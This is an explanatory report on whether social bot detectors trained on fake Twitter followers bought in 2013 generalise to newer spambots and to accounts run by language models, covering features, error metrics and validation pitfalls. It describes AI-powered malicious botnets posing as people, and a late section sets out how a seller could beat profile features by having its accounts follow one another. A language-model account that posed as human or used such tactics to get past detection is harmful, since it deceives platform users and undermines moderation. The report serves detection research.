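# Do social bot detectors trained on purchased fake followers recognise accounts run by language models?

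## What is a feature-based bot detector, and what does it mean for it to generalise?

A social bot is a social media account that software controls wholly or partly. Some bots openly post news headlines or disaster warnings. Others pose as people to sell something, push a political message or make somebody look popular. Since about 2010, computer scientists have built programs to tell bots from people, most of them for Twitter (renamed X in 2023), which for years let researchers collect account data for free. A common design is the feature-based detector, a classifier that turns each account into a list of measured properties and learns which values indicate a bot from labelled examples, so what it learns depends on those examples. One widely used set of bot examples consists of fake followers that researchers bought from online sellers in April 2013. Accounts run by large language models,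 programs that generate text in response to instructions, appeared on the same platform about a decade later, and a detector trained on the older accounts may not recognise them.

### The accounts in question

Researchers do not agree on what a social bot is. Ferrara, Varol and colleagues (2015), in *The Rise of Social Bots*, described it as an algorithm that produces content and interacts with humans while trying to emulate them, which excludes an account that only follows others and never writes. Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, count any fully or partly automated account, because they consider automation a more objective criterion than intent or skill at imitation. This report uses their definition, which includes cyborgs, accounts that software and a person run together.

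A purchased fake follower is an account sold to raise a customer's follower count, so it doesn't need to write much or hold a conversation. Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues bought the 2013 set, and their paper *Fame for sale* (2015) listed fake followers as a separate kind of anomalous account, alongside bots and cyborgs. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) called them a type of automated account. The difference matters a little, because the label "fake" in the 2013 set means only that somebody offered the account for sale, not that anybody observed software controlling it.

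Social spambots are promotional bots built to resemble ordinary users. Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017) presented them as a new generation of spambots in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*. The most elaborate group they described had stolen photographs, invented biographies and thousands of followers, most of them genuine. These accounts posted a few quotations, songs and videos a day, with promotional posts in between. Older spambots posted the same scam links or job offers repeatedly.

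A language-model account is one whose posts, replies or choice of actions come from a large language model. Recent papers such as *TRACE-Bot* (2026) use the term "LLM-driven social bot" for much the same thing, but the term covers arrangements that differ a good deal:

- The model only writes posts. A script or a person decides when to post and whom to follow, and calls the model for the wording.
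- The model also replies, so that its text depends on what other users have just written. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, concluded that the Twitter accounts they studied worked this way, with preset rules governing everything else.
- The model chooses the actions. On Chirper.ai, a social platform whose users are all language models, each account receives a list of options (post, search, like, reply, follow, unfollow) and picks one, as *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) describes. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), researchers ran test accounts in which a model looked at each post in the feed and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

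The last arrangement exists, though both examples come from an all-AI platform or a research audit. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous "swarms", networks of such accounts acting together, were yet running influence operations at scale. If a script still picks whom to follow and when to post, that script, rather than the language model, determines much of what a detector measures.

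### One account through a detector

Suppose a Twitter account is 400 days old, has 60 followers, follows 900 accounts (which Twitter researchers call its friends), and has posted 45 times. It might be a fake follower or a person who mostly reads. The detector first turns the account into numbers.

| Feature family | What it measures | The invented account |
|---|---|---|
| Account-history | Age, follower, friend and post counts, their ratios, profile fields | 400 days; 60 followers; 900 friends; 45 posts; 15 friends per follower; biography present |
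| Content | What the account writes: links, hashtags, repetition, wording | Links in 9 of 45 posts (20%); no repeated posts |
| Relationship | The account's neighbours in the follow network | 45 of its 900 friends follow it back (5%) |
| Timing | When and in what order the account acts | 9 days between posts on average |

Other authors group features into different families. Ferrara and colleagues list six classes, including a separate one for the emotional tone of posts, which would fall under content in the table. Timing features can measure more than averages. *TRACE-Bot* treats an account's actions as a sequence and measures how far a computer can compress it, since repetitive behaviour compresses more. The number of features also varies greatly. Botometer, a widely used public detector built at Indiana University, computes more than 1,000 per account.

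The families also differ in how much data they require. Twitter returned the follower, friend and post counts together with the profile. To compute the share of returned follows, a researcher also needs lists of the account's connections, and some relationship features require data on each of the 900 friends. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023), in *Social Bots*, note that Twitter's limits on data requests made this so slow that many methods could not process large datasets. Even a detector with excellent relationship features may therefore be impractical for almost everyone.

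A feature-based detector takes the invented account's follower count, 60, as a feature and learns the cut-off in training. Bloggers used to publish rules of thumb that set the cut-off in advance, such as "a real account has at least 30 followers", which the invented account passes.

Suppose the training data hold 1,000 purchased followers and 1,000 people. A decision tree, one of the simpler learning methods, tests many possible cuts on the features, keeps the one that best separates the two labels, and repeats the search within each resulting group. One tree might cut first at 10% returned follows and next at 50 posts. The invented account, with 5% and 45, falls into a group where most of the training accounts were fake, so this tree classifies it as a bot. A random forest grows many such trees, each on a different random sample of the data. Another tree might cut first on account age and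 classify the same account as a person. If 42 out of 100 trees classify the account as a bot, its score is 0.42.

Early versions of Botometer worked like this, and Yang and colleagues report that users very often misread the result as a probability. A score of 0.42 does not mean that 42% of accounts with that score are bots. The forest in the example learned from equal numbers of bots and humans, and on a platform where one account in fifty is a bot, most accounts scoring 0.42 could well be human. Later versions show a score between 0 and 5 instead.

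The last step is to choose a threshold, so whether a detector "caught" or "missed" an account depends on both the score and the threshold. The invented account is classed as human at a threshold of 0.5 but as a bot at 0.3. Both thresholds have been used in practice. *Red Bots Do It Better* (2019) used 0.3 instead of the customary 0.5 after Botometer's developers recalibrated the scores. Yang and Menczer used 2.5 on the five-point scale.

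### Counting the errors

Researchers judge a detector by running it on accounts already labelled as bots or people and counting four outcomes. Here is an invented test with 200 bots and 800 people.

| | Flagged as bot | Cleared as human |
|---|---|---|
| Actual bots (200) | 150 true positives (TP) | 50 false negatives (FN) |
| Actual humans (800) | 80 false positives (FP) | 720 true negatives (TN) |

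Recall is the share of actual bots that the detector flags, TP / (TP + FN) = 150/200 = 0.75. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are actually bots, TP / (TP + FP) = 150/230, or about 0.65. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.70 here. F1 does not count the 720 people the detector correctly cleared.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, comes to 0.87. This flatters the detector, since a program that cleared every account without looking would score 0.80. Balanced accuracy averages the share of bots caught and the share of humans cleared: (0.75 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.825. The lazy program gets 0.5, the same as guessing. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) also uses all four counts:

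MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

MCC ranges from −1 (complete disagreement with the labels) to 1 (complete agreement), with 0 for guessing. In the example it is 0.62. Cresci and colleagues preferred MCC in their 2015 study.

Precision depends heavily on how many bots the test set contains. If the same detector, still catching 75% of bots and clearing 90% of people, is run on 20 bots and 980 people, it flags 15 bots and 98 people. Recall and balanced accuracy stay the same, but precision drops from 0.65 to 0.13 and F1 drops to 0.23. Published test sets are often half bots, so precision measured on them is a poor guide to precision on a whole platform.

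AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly picked bot scores higher than a randomly picked human, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A high AUC can therefore hide a failure at the threshold in use. If new bots all score between 0.3 and 0.4 while people score below 0.2, the AUC is 1, but recall at a threshold of 0.5 is zero. A lower threshold would fix this, but no threshold would help if bots and people had the same distribution of scores.

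Some tests contain only bots, so they can measure recall but not false alarms. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (Rodič, 2025) lists eleven ways of measuring performance in this literature, so headline figures from different papers are often not comparable.

### Why a random tenth is an easy test

Researchers usually test a detector with tenfold cross-validation. They shuffle the dataset, split it into ten parts, train the detector on nine and test it on the tenth, then repeat until each part has been used for testing. In each round, the test accounts are kept out of the training data, which guards against the detector simply memorising individual accounts.

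But the tenth part comes from the same collection as the other nine. If a seller registered all its fake followers in one week, some of them will be in the training data and some in the test data, and a detector that has learned only the registration week will score very well. It therefore makes sense to call such a test in-sample with respect to the collection, even though a statistician would call the individual accounts out of sample. Cresci and colleagues, in their 2023 critique, call performance on held-out known data merely a proxy for performance on the unknown bots that a detector is meant to find.

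A detector generalises to the extent that its performance holds up on accounts that differ from its training accounts in some stated way. Papers tend to leave out what that difference is. A held-out family test removes one kind of bot, such as social spambots, from the training data and then tests on that kind. If the human accounts for training and testing come from the same pool, the main difference is the bots. A test on a new dataset usually changes the humans and the labelling too. A test on data from a later year may change all of these and the platform as well.

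The human accounts in training data get less attention than they should. For their 2017 data, Cresci and colleagues sent randomly chosen Twitter users a simple question and certified as human only those who answered. This is a sensible way to be sure of the label, but people who answer strangers are probably more active than people who ignore them. A detector trained on such a group may learn to treat low activity as a sign of automation, and would then misjudge the quiet reader in the example above.

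Platforms also change what researchers can measure. In 2019, for privacy reasons, Twitter began returning "false" for every account in the field that had shown whether a user had enabled location sharing. Yang and colleagues say this field had been an important feature for bot detection. After the change, a detector could receive a different value for an account whose behaviour had not changed. In 2023 the company ended free data access, which made new test sets hard to collect.

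Labels can also make a detector's score misleading. An annotator who asks whether an account can hold a conversation will mark a cyborg as human, while a detector built on the automation definition should flag it. This counts as a false positive, although the only disagreement is over the definition of a bot. Worse, a label can leak into the features. If a researcher picks the human examples from accounts that Twitter had verified, and then gives the detector verified status as a feature, the detector can score very well by learning the selection rule, without learning anything about bots.

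Generation shift is a change in the bots themselves between the time of training and the time of use. Dataset shift is any difference between training and test accounts, including differences in how researchers collected and labelled them. Generation shift is therefore one form of dataset shift, and a fall in recall on a newer dataset shows that dataset shift occurred but not that the bots changed. For example, if a detector trained on one seller's followers misses followers that another seller supplied in the same month, a new generation of bots cannot be the reason, and the training set was too narrow.

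A more specific claim is that language models defeat particular features. A detector that relies on account age because its training fakes were all a few weeks old would miss a seven-year-old account whether a language model or a person ran it. To attribute a miss to the language model, an experiment has to show that some feature takes a different value because the model wrote the text or chose the action.

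## What did detectors trained on purchased followers learn?

Cresci and colleagues needed accounts already labelled as fake or human for their 2015 study, *Fame for sale*. Researchers usually got such labels by reading and judging each account. In an earlier technical report, *A Fake Follower Story*, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2014) objected that this is slow and that human judges make mistakes. Researchers who buy the fake accounts themselves don't have to judge whether they are fake.

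### The accounts on each side

In April 2013 the team found three sellers through ordinary web searches and ordered 1,000 followers from each, paying fastfollowerz $19, intertwitter $14 and twittertechnology $13. Fastfollowerz delivered 1,169 accounts and intertwitter 1,337. Twitter suspended 155 of the twittertechnology accounts almost immediately, before the team could download their data, which left 845. The resulting set of 3,351 fake accounts therefore excluded the ones that Twitter had found easiest to catch.

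The human accounts came from two sources. In December 2012 the team opened a Twitter account called @TheFakeProject and asked people to follow it only if they were not fake. It sent each of the 574 followers a private link to a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that programs usually can't solve. The 469 who solved it were researchers, journalists and social media experts, mostly Italian. The other 1,481 accounts had posted with the hashtag #elezioni2013 around the Italian election of February 2013. The team removed politicians, journalists, bloggers and anyone else officially involved in politics, sampled the rest, and had two sociologists check the profiles and posts by hand for about two months.

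The team randomly selected 1,950 of the fake accounts to match the 1,950 human ones, giving a balanced set of 3,900. It kept the remaining 1,401 fakes for a later test. Other researchers have since reused these accounts in their benchmarks. The averages below are calculated from the study's totals.

| Group | Accounts | Followers | Friends | Posts collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastfollowerz | 1,169 | 10 | 216 | 20 |
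| intertwitter | 1,337 | 17 | 387 | 44 |
| twittertechnology | 845 | 34 | 864 | 135 |
| **Fakes in the balanced set** | 1,950 | 18 | 451 | 61 |
| CAPTCHA volunteers | 469 | 551 | 515 | 1,202 |
| Election tweeters | 1,481 | 1,031 | 451 | 1,396 |
| **All humans** | 1,950 | 916 | 466 | 1,350 |

The fakes followed about as many accounts as the humans did, but they had very few followers and had posted very little. The gap in posts is probably wider than the table shows, because Twitter returned at most 3,200 posts per account. The follower averages need to be read with care, because a few popular people raise the human figure. Of the 1,950 humans, 1,087 followed more than twice as many accounts as followed them, and 368 had fewer than 30 followers.

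The purchased accounts also differ by seller. On average, a twittertechnology account followed four times as many accounts as a fastfollowerz account and had posted about seven times as much. The team pooled accounts from all three sellers before drawing the balanced set, so it did not test whether a detector trained on accounts from two sellers would recognise accounts from the third.

How the team chose its humans also affects the features. It discarded election tweeters who had no biography or no profile picture, and everyone in that group had, by definition, used a hashtag. The fakes did not have to meet any of these conditions. The 2014 report counts 144 humans without a biography. If the screening worked, all 144 were CAPTCHA volunteers, which is 31% of that group, compared with 32% of the fakes. So in this dataset a missing biography mostly shows that an account did not pass through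 the election screening, and it barely helps to tell whether the account is for sale.

### Why the bloggers' rules failed

Camisani-Calzolari wrote the most detailed of the checklists that bloggers and marketing firms published, a set of 22 rules, and applied it in 2012 to the followers of Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. An account usually earns one human point for each rule it meets, such as having a profile picture, at least 30 followers or at least 50 posts, but it earns two for having been retweeted and three for using Twitter through several different apps. For most rules, failing adds a bot point. If the human points exceed the bot points, the account counts as human. A shortfall of up to four points makes it neutral, and a larger one makes it a bot.

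Cresci and colleagues ran this algorithm on all 3,351 purchased followers. It flagged 185, classed 2,889 as human and classed 277 as neutral. On the balanced set, its recall was 0.062, excluding the accounts it called neutral. Its precision was 0.974 because it flagged only three human accounts, but its overall accuracy was 0.548, barely better than guessing.

The checklist gave the fakes points for features that sellers advertised. In the 2014 report, all 1,950 had a name, 1,948 had a picture, 1,857 had used punctuation and 1,513 had used a hashtag. Sellers knew that customers looked for these features. *Followers or Phantoms?* (Aggarwal and Kumaraguru, 2014) quotes another seller's promise that "you won't see any profiles with egg images", the egg being Twitter's default picture.

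A hypothetical fake that matched the majority of fakes on every rule would earn 11 human points and 9 bot points, and so pass as human. Three of the 11 come from the rule about several apps, and the count behind that rule looks wrong. According to the report, 1,832 fakes met it, yet 1,521 had never posted from anywhere except Twitter's own website. If the hypothetical fake fails that rule, it earns 8 human points and 10 bot points, which makes it neutral, so the algorithm still would not flag it.

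Other checklists did no better. The blog State of Search treated posting through the API, the interface that lets programs and apps use Twitter, as suspicious. The team counted every post made outside the Twitter website as an API post, and by that definition 1,917 humans and 429 fakes had used the API. The rule's Matthews correlation was −0.779, so reversing it would have made a good detector. The analytics company Socialbakers flagged accounts that repeated a post more than three times, but these included 623 humans and only 30 fakes. The company's limit of 50 friends per follower flagged only one human but found just 316 fakes.

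Across all the checklists, three rules reached a Matthews correlation of 0.6, the team's threshold for a good rule: at least 30 followers, at least 50 posts, and at least one post mentioning another user. All three measure whether an account is active or known to other users.

### What separated the two groups

Part of the trouble was that each rule fixed its cut-off in advance. To compare rules with the measurements behind them, the team used information gain, which is the drop in uncertainty about the label once the value of a feature is known:

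information gain = H(label) − H(label | feature)

H is entropy, measured in bits. With equal numbers of fakes and humans, H(label) is 1, so the gain runs from 0 (the feature is useless) to 1 (the feature fully determines the label). The rule of 30 followers splits the accounts into two groups. The group below the cut-off has 1,852 fakes and 368 humans, so it is 83% fake and has an entropy of 0.65. The group above has 98 fakes and 1,582 humans, with an entropy of 0.32. The average entropy, weighted by group size, is 0.507, so the gain is 1 − 0.507 = 0.493.

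The rule that checks whether an account has ever used a hashtag has a gain of 0.1. The underlying measurement has a gain of 0.677 when the cut-off is learned from the data. Some of that is because most of the humans were recruited through a hashtag, but the gain also rises for features with no such link. A rule that checks whether an account has no posts has a gain of 0.02, while the number of posts has a gain of 0.621.

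The feature with the highest gain, 0.905, is the share of the accounts a user follows that follow the user back. Yang, Harkreader and Gu designed this feature in *Die Free or Live Hard?* (2011) to detect spammers, who follow strangers in bulk and cannot make them follow back.

For the purchased followers, much of what the share of returned follows captured was already visible in the follower and friend counts. An account cannot have more returned follows than followers. The fakes in the balanced set had 34,553 followers and 879,580 friends (accounts they followed) in total, so at most 3.9% of their follows can have been returned.

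The strongest feature that needs only those counts is friends divided by followers squared, with a gain of 0.733. It came from a spam detector that Stringhini, Kruegel and Vigna, in *Detecting Spammers on Social Networks*, built in 2010. They began with friends divided by followers, but this also gave high values to ordinary people with about 300 followers who followed thousands of news accounts and the like. Dividing by followers a second time brings such people down:

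- 3,000 friends and 300 followers: the plain ratio is 10 and the squared version 0.03.
- The average purchased follower, with 451 friends and 18 followers: about 25 and 1.4.
- The average human in the study, with 466 friends and 916 followers: 0.5 and 0.0006.

The average fake and the average human differ by a factor of 50 on the plain ratio and about 2,600 on the squared version. The invented account from the previous section, with 900 friends and 60 followers, scores 0.25 on the squared version, much closer to the fakes. The number of friends alone has a gain of just 0.263, which is expected because fakes and humans have nearly the same number of friends on average.

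The team then trained eight kinds of classifier on the balanced set, each with two different feature sets, and tested them by tenfold cross-validation. A random forest reached an accuracy of 0.991 with nine features from Yang and colleagues, and 0.981 with five from Stringhini and colleagues. The weakest of the 16 combinations, a logistic regression, reached 0.927. A random forest that used every feature and rule in the study reached 0.994, missing 19 fakes and misclassifying 6 humans as fake.

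To limit overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training accounts, the team pruned its decision trees heavily. A tree with only five end points, using the squared ratio, the friend count and the share of posts with links, still scored 0.964. A tree this small is less likely to have learned quirks of individual accounts, but it could still have learned quirks shared by the whole purchase. Its high score also suggests that the two groups were very different to begin with.

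### A detector that reads only the profile

Twitter limited data requests, so finding what share of an account's follows were returned was slow, which would be a problem for somebody checking an account with 100,000 followers. Cresci and colleagues sorted all the features into three classes by the data they require.

| Class | Data needed for each follower | Limits in the study | Minimum time for 100,000 followers |
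|---|---|---|---|
| A | Profile | 100 profiles per request, 12 requests a minute | 83 minutes |
| B | Posts | 200 posts per request, 12 requests a minute | 6 days |
| C | Lists of friends and followers | 5,000 names per request, 1 request a minute | 139 days |

Collecting the Class C data at this rate would have taken at least 228 years for the singer Katy Perry, who then had the most followers on Twitter, at about 60 million.

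The team therefore trained classifiers on the 19 Class A features alone. The random forest's accuracy fell only from 0.994 to 0.987, with 39 fakes missed and 13 humans flagged. This result was very useful for anyone who wanted to audit a politician's followers. But the detector used only counts, account age and whether certain profile fields were filled in, and did not analyse any posts.

The team then ranked the 19 features by retraining the classifiers without each one in turn and testing them on new accounts. The squared ratio came first with a score of 1, followed by account age (0.919) and number of posts (0.816). Whether the profile has a name came fourth (0.782), but all 3,900 training accounts had one, so the classifiers could learn nothing from that feature. A useless feature must therefore score roughly 0.78, and only three features clearly scored higher, so the team's conclusion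 that all 19 contributed significantly cannot be right.

### The reverse of a spambot

Two of those three, the squared ratio and the number of posts, measure how little an account has done and how few people have noticed it. By contrast, the spammers that earlier detectors targeted had to post to earn money, and they posted mostly links. More than 72% of the purchased followers had links in less than 5% of their posts, compared with 14% of the humans. So a high share of links, previously a sign of a spammer, was a sign of a human in this dataset.

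The findings on posting through the API also differed. Yang and colleagues found more of it among spammers, while Cresci and colleagues found essentially none in 78% of the purchased followers. The two results are only loosely comparable, because Yang and colleagues counted only posts from unregistered third-party programs, while Cresci and colleagues counted everything posted away from the Twitter website, including posts from an iPhone. The 78% figure therefore shows that most of the purchased followers rarely, if ever, posted from phones or apps, but it is weaker evidence about automation.

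Cresci and colleagues described the fake followers as more passive than spammers and said that they do not post with automated tools, which spammers usually use. Software may well have registered the accounts and made them follow customers, but the features don't record this. The classifier could learn only how idle accounts made for sale differ from the accounts of Italians who were tweeting about an election or volunteering for a study of Twitter.

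### New humans, old fakes

A detector of this kind ought to have trouble with people who rarely use their accounts, and one of the team's tests shows whether it does. The team sampled 1,000 accounts with randomly chosen Twitter ID numbers and, as a separate group, 1,500 random followers of Barack Obama. It added the 1,401 purchased followers left over from the balanced set to each group. More than 70% of the sampled accounts had not posted in the three months before the team collected them, so few of their owners would have answered a CAPTCHA. The team instead labelled all the sampled accounts human, relying on Twitter's statement that fewer than 5% of accounts were false or spam.

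| Classifier (profile features only) | Accuracy in cross-validation | Accuracy, random accounts | Random accounts flagged | Accuracy, Obama's followers | Obama's followers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.987 | 0.975 | 2.5% | 0.929 | 11% |
| Decision tree | 0.983 | 0.904 | 15% | 0.902 | 13% |
| Adaptive boosting | 0.972 | 0.767 | 47% | 0.862 | 21% |
| Bayesian network | 0.966 | 0.891 | 19% | 0.786 | 36% |
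| Logistic regression | 0.971 | 0.551 | 3% | 0.615 | 7% |

The shares flagged are calculated from the precision and recall in the study. The random forest still performed well on a random sample of Twitter. Adaptive boosting, which builds a series of small trees that each focus on the errors of the earlier ones, had looked nearly as good in cross-validation, but it flagged almost half of the random sample. The purchased followers were the same in both tests, so replacing active humans with ordinary, mostly quiet ones was enough to cause this.

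Logistic regression failed in the opposite way, missing about three quarters of the fakes. The leftover fakes were a random remainder of the same purchase, so a detector that caught 98% of fakes in cross-validation should have caught a similar share here. Both tests also contain the same 1,401 fakes, yet a nearest-neighbour classifier had a recall of 0.944 in one and 0.655 in the other. The same trained classifier would produce the same results on identical data, so either the classifiers or the feature values must have differed between the tests. Rescaling the features separately for each test could have caused this. The low recall of logistic regression is therefore poor evidence about how well detectors trained on purchased followers generalise.

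The labels on Obama's followers are also doubtful. Earlier in the same paper, the team warned that Twitter's 5% estimate can't be assumed to hold for the followers of a single account. IIT-CNR, the Italian research institute behind the project, published results from its own detection engine that classed 8.5% of Obama's followers as fake, 57.1% as inactive and 34.4% as genuine. Some of the 11% that the random forest flagged may therefore have been fake, although an estimate from the same group's detector can't settle that. A classifier that has only the labels "fake" and "human" must also assign one of them to every inactive account, and by the engine's count those are more than half of Obama's followers.

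Even the good results look weaker when a realistic share of accounts is fake. If 5% of 10,000 accounts are fake, a detector with the error rates the random forest had on random accounts flags about 490 fakes and 240 humans, for a precision of 0.67. With the error rates it had on Obama's followers, precision is 0.31, assuming the labels are correct.

This validation used new human accounts, but its main limit is that the fakes came from the same three sellers and the same month as the training fakes. The random forest's recall of 0.975 shows that it could recognise more fakes from the same stock, but not whether it could recognise fakes from other sellers.

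### What a purchase proves

Cresci and colleagues called the fake followers they bought illustrative rather than exhaustive, and argued that they represented what a buyer could easily find on the web. Other teams bought from the same market, so this claim can be checked.

Aggarwal and Kumaraguru bought followers from two sellers, in October 2013 and April 2014, for $9.99 and $1 per thousand. They sent the followers to brand-new accounts with empty profiles, so any followers almost certainly came from the seller. Idle accounts were again common, with about 45% of the 12,436 accounts they received not having posted in two years. But at one of the sellers, 64% of the accounts had no biography, twice the share in the 2013 set. About 10% of the purchased accounts posted almost nothing but retweets, whereas only 14 of the 1,950 fakes in the balanced set had at least 90% retweets. The content available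 to a detector would therefore have changed within a year, even without a new generation of bots.

Aggarwal and Kumaraguru owned the accounts being followed, so they could also check the follower list every hour. They found that 928 of 1,090 followers from one seller had unfollowed at least once, and that accounts kept leaving and returning. Their highest counts, over 1,300 departures in 1,400 hourly checks, can't be literally correct because an account has to return before it can leave again. They may have counted the hours of absence. Still, State of Search's rule that rapid following and unfollowing is a warning sign may have been one of the better ones. Cresci and colleagues had left it out because checking it requires constant monitoring.

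A buyer also cannot be sure what kind of account was sold. *Follow the Green* (Stringhini, Wang and colleagues, 2013) found that some sellers supplied invented accounts while others ran pyramid schemes, in which real users gave the seller control of their accounts in return for a few free followers. The seller then made those accounts follow paying customers. A classifier trained on such accounts would learn to flag real people. Stringhini, Wang and colleagues bought followers from Intertwitter, which supplied the largest part of the 2013 set, in March 2013, a few weeks before Cresci and colleagues did. They judged that it probably sold invented accounts because it offered no free subscription that could recruit real users. Their list of the 13 most prominent sellers does not include fastfollowerz or twittertechnology.

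Purchases can produce very effective labels when they cover more of the market. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues monitored 27 merchants who sold whole accounts, including login details. According to an article published by the RCMP, Canada's federal police, they bought 121,027 accounts between June 2012 and April 2013, typically at $40 per thousand. A classifier built from these purchases found several million more accounts sold through the same market, and the researchers disabled 95% of them with Twitter's help. Twitter's cooperation also let them use traces left at registration, such as how an account had been signed up, which most researchers cannot do. These traces reflect how the seller created the account, and the buyer cannot easily change them afterwards.

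### How a seller could get past it

Follower counts are much easier to change. Yang and colleagues had already found spammers buying followers, at about half a cent to five cents each, to improve their ratios of followers to friends. They rated 24 features by how much it would cost a spammer to evade them. They rated the numbers of followers, friends and posts as weak, the share of follows that are returned as middling, and account age as strong, because nobody can backdate a registration and established accounts are expensive to buy.

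Cresci and colleagues expected something similar to happen to their own detector. They warned that the makers of fake followers could disguise their accounts to evade the simplest profile features, and that researchers would have to keep monitoring and updating the features. For suspicious accounts, they suggested using the Class B and Class C data, which take longer to collect.

A seller would not need to buy anything. If it made each account in its stock follow 200 of the others, and those 200 followed back, the average fake would have about 218 followers and 651 friends. Its squared ratio would fall from 1.4 to 0.014, and at least 31% of the accounts it follows would follow it back, above the Twitter-wide average of 22.1% that Yang and colleagues cite. A detector could still look for the unnaturally dense cluster this creates, but only with relationship data that takes months to collect.

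## What happened when bots began to imitate ordinary users?

The fake followers on sale in 2013 did little to look like people, but researchers were already finding more convincing spammers. Cresci's 2020 review divides the history of Twitter bots into three waves. Until about 2011, bots had few connections and few posts, and showed clear signs of automation. Second-wave bots had fuller profiles and more followers, often because they followed one another, and no longer repeated a single message. The third wave, which the review dates from 2016, consists of social spambots, built to pass as ordinary users. Katyal (2026) still uses this history in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, crediting the 2017 dataset of social spambots with first showing that older classifiers "degraded sharply" on them.

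### The second wave

The evidence for the second wave comes mainly from *Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers*, which extended *Die Free or Live Hard?* in 2013. Yang, Harkreader and Gu collected 485,721 accounts and searched their posts for links to malicious or phishing sites. They checked the links against Google's blacklist and opened them in a browser on a virtual machine to see whether the pages tampered with the computer. They then checked by hand the accounts with such links in more than 10% of their posts, and identified 2,060 spammers.

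The researchers then ran four existing detectors on their data. The best missed about a quarter of the spammers and the worst about 40%, while a detector using a new set of features missed 15%. To explain the misses, the researchers described how a spammer could buy or swap followers, post more often, and mix harmless posts with malicious ones. The spammer could also use public tools to reword one post into hundreds of versions with the same meaning.

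This is good evidence that spammers could evade detectors, but weaker evidence that they had changed, because the team had no earlier sample collected in the same way. The missed spammers were also bound to resemble ordinary users, since that is usually why a detector misses an account. The team also excluded accounts that only advertised, which some earlier studies had counted as spammers, so the four detectors were tested on a different kind of spammer as well as a possibly newer one.

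The waves also overlapped for a simple commercial reason: the followers on sale to second-wave spammers in 2013 looked like first-wave bots.

### Three new campaigns

The main evidence on the third wave is *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, in which Cresci and colleagues compared three groups of new bots with four groups of "traditional" spambots and the purchased followers.

| Group | Accounts | Average year of creation | Share Twitter suspended |
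|---|---|---|---|
| New: retweeters of a candidate for mayor of Rome | 991 | 2012 | 4.6% |
| New: promoters of the phone app Talnts | 3,457 | 2014 | 3.9% |
| New: advertisers of products on Amazon | 464 | 2011 | 0% |
| Traditional: Yang and colleagues' spammers | 1,000 | 2009 | 8.6% |
| Traditional: prize scammers | 100 | 2014 | 99% |
| Traditional: job-offer bots, first group | 433 | 2013 | not reported |
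| Traditional: job-offer bots, second group | 1,128 | 2009 | not reported |
| Purchased followers | 3,351 | 2012 | 73.5% |
| Genuine accounts | 3,474 | 2011 | 0.2% |

A marketing firm hired by the candidate used the Rome bots in a campaign that the team dates to 2014. Whenever the candidate posted, all the bots retweeted the post within minutes. In between, they posted quotations, and dozens of people replied to these but got no answer.

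The years in the table don't fit a sequence of generations very well. The Amazon bots were created in 2011 on average, when the first wave was supposedly ending, while the prize scammers, which count as traditional, date from 2014. An operator can change what an old account does, so the year it was created may not be the year it began behaving this way. But in every new group, the average account was created at least two years before 2016, the supposed start of the third wave. This suggests that 2016 is roughly when researchers began to write about such bots, and that crude and polished bots were running at the same time.

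Polished bots would still be a problem for a detector trained on purchased followers. In *Social Fingerprinting*, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017) published the total connections of two of the new groups, and the averages below are calculated from those totals. The last column uses the averages to calculate the squared ratio, which is the best profile feature for catching purchased followers.

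| Group | Followers | Friends | Posts collected | Friends ÷ followers² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchased followers, balanced set | 18 | 451 | 61 | 1.4 |
| Rome bots | 4,068 | 4,059 | 1,625 | 0.0002 |
| Amazon bots | 2,915 | 1,765 | 3,057 | 0.0002 |
| Humans in the 2017 data | 1,364 | 620 | 2,411 | 0.0003 |

By this measure, the new bots look slightly more human on average than the human accounts do. Averages can hide a lot of variation, but tests that leave a bot family out of training measure the effect directly on these same bots. The Talnts bots may also have been easier to catch because they had posted only about 124 times on average, much closer to the figure for purchased followers than to the figure for humans.

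### What Twitter removed

To find out which bots Twitter could recognise, the team waited years and then queried each account. Twitter's error codes show whether the company suspended an account or its owner deleted it. According to Cresci's review, Twitter had removed 5% of the newer bots and 60% of the older ones.

Pooling the groups gives similar suspension rates, 3.7% for the newer bots and 59% for the older ones. But purchased followers make up three quarters of the older pool. Without them the older rate drops to 17%, and for Yang and colleagues' spammers alone it is 8.6%, not very far from the 4.6% of the Rome bots. The comparison does not include the two groups of job-offer bots, which total 1,561 accounts.

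A low suspension rate is poor evidence that bots are hard to recognise, because the rate also depends on which behaviour the company forbids and how hard it tries to find it. Yang and colleagues selected their spammers with a public blacklist and an automated browser. Twitter could presumably have found these accounts too, yet 89% were still active. Twitter suspended none of the Amazon bots, although a public detector caught 95% of them in the same study.

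Cresci and colleagues ruled out account age as the explanation, because Twitter had suspended nearly all of the prize scammers even though they were younger than most of the social spambots. The team concluded that suspension depends on an account's type, design and behaviour. That is sensible, but it also means that the removal rates are weak evidence of change over time.

### What people recognised

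The team then paid workers on the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower ten cents for every five accounts they classified. At least three workers judged each account, and the majority decided. The 247 workers whose answers counted recognised 91% of the traditional spambots and 92% of the genuine accounts, but only 24% of the social spambots.

The 24% is recall, the share of social spambots that the workers flagged, so it does not mean they did worse than guessing. They called most accounts genuine when they saw nothing wrong, and they flagged 8% of the humans. Balanced accuracy was therefore about 0.58 on the new bots and 0.92 on the old ones.

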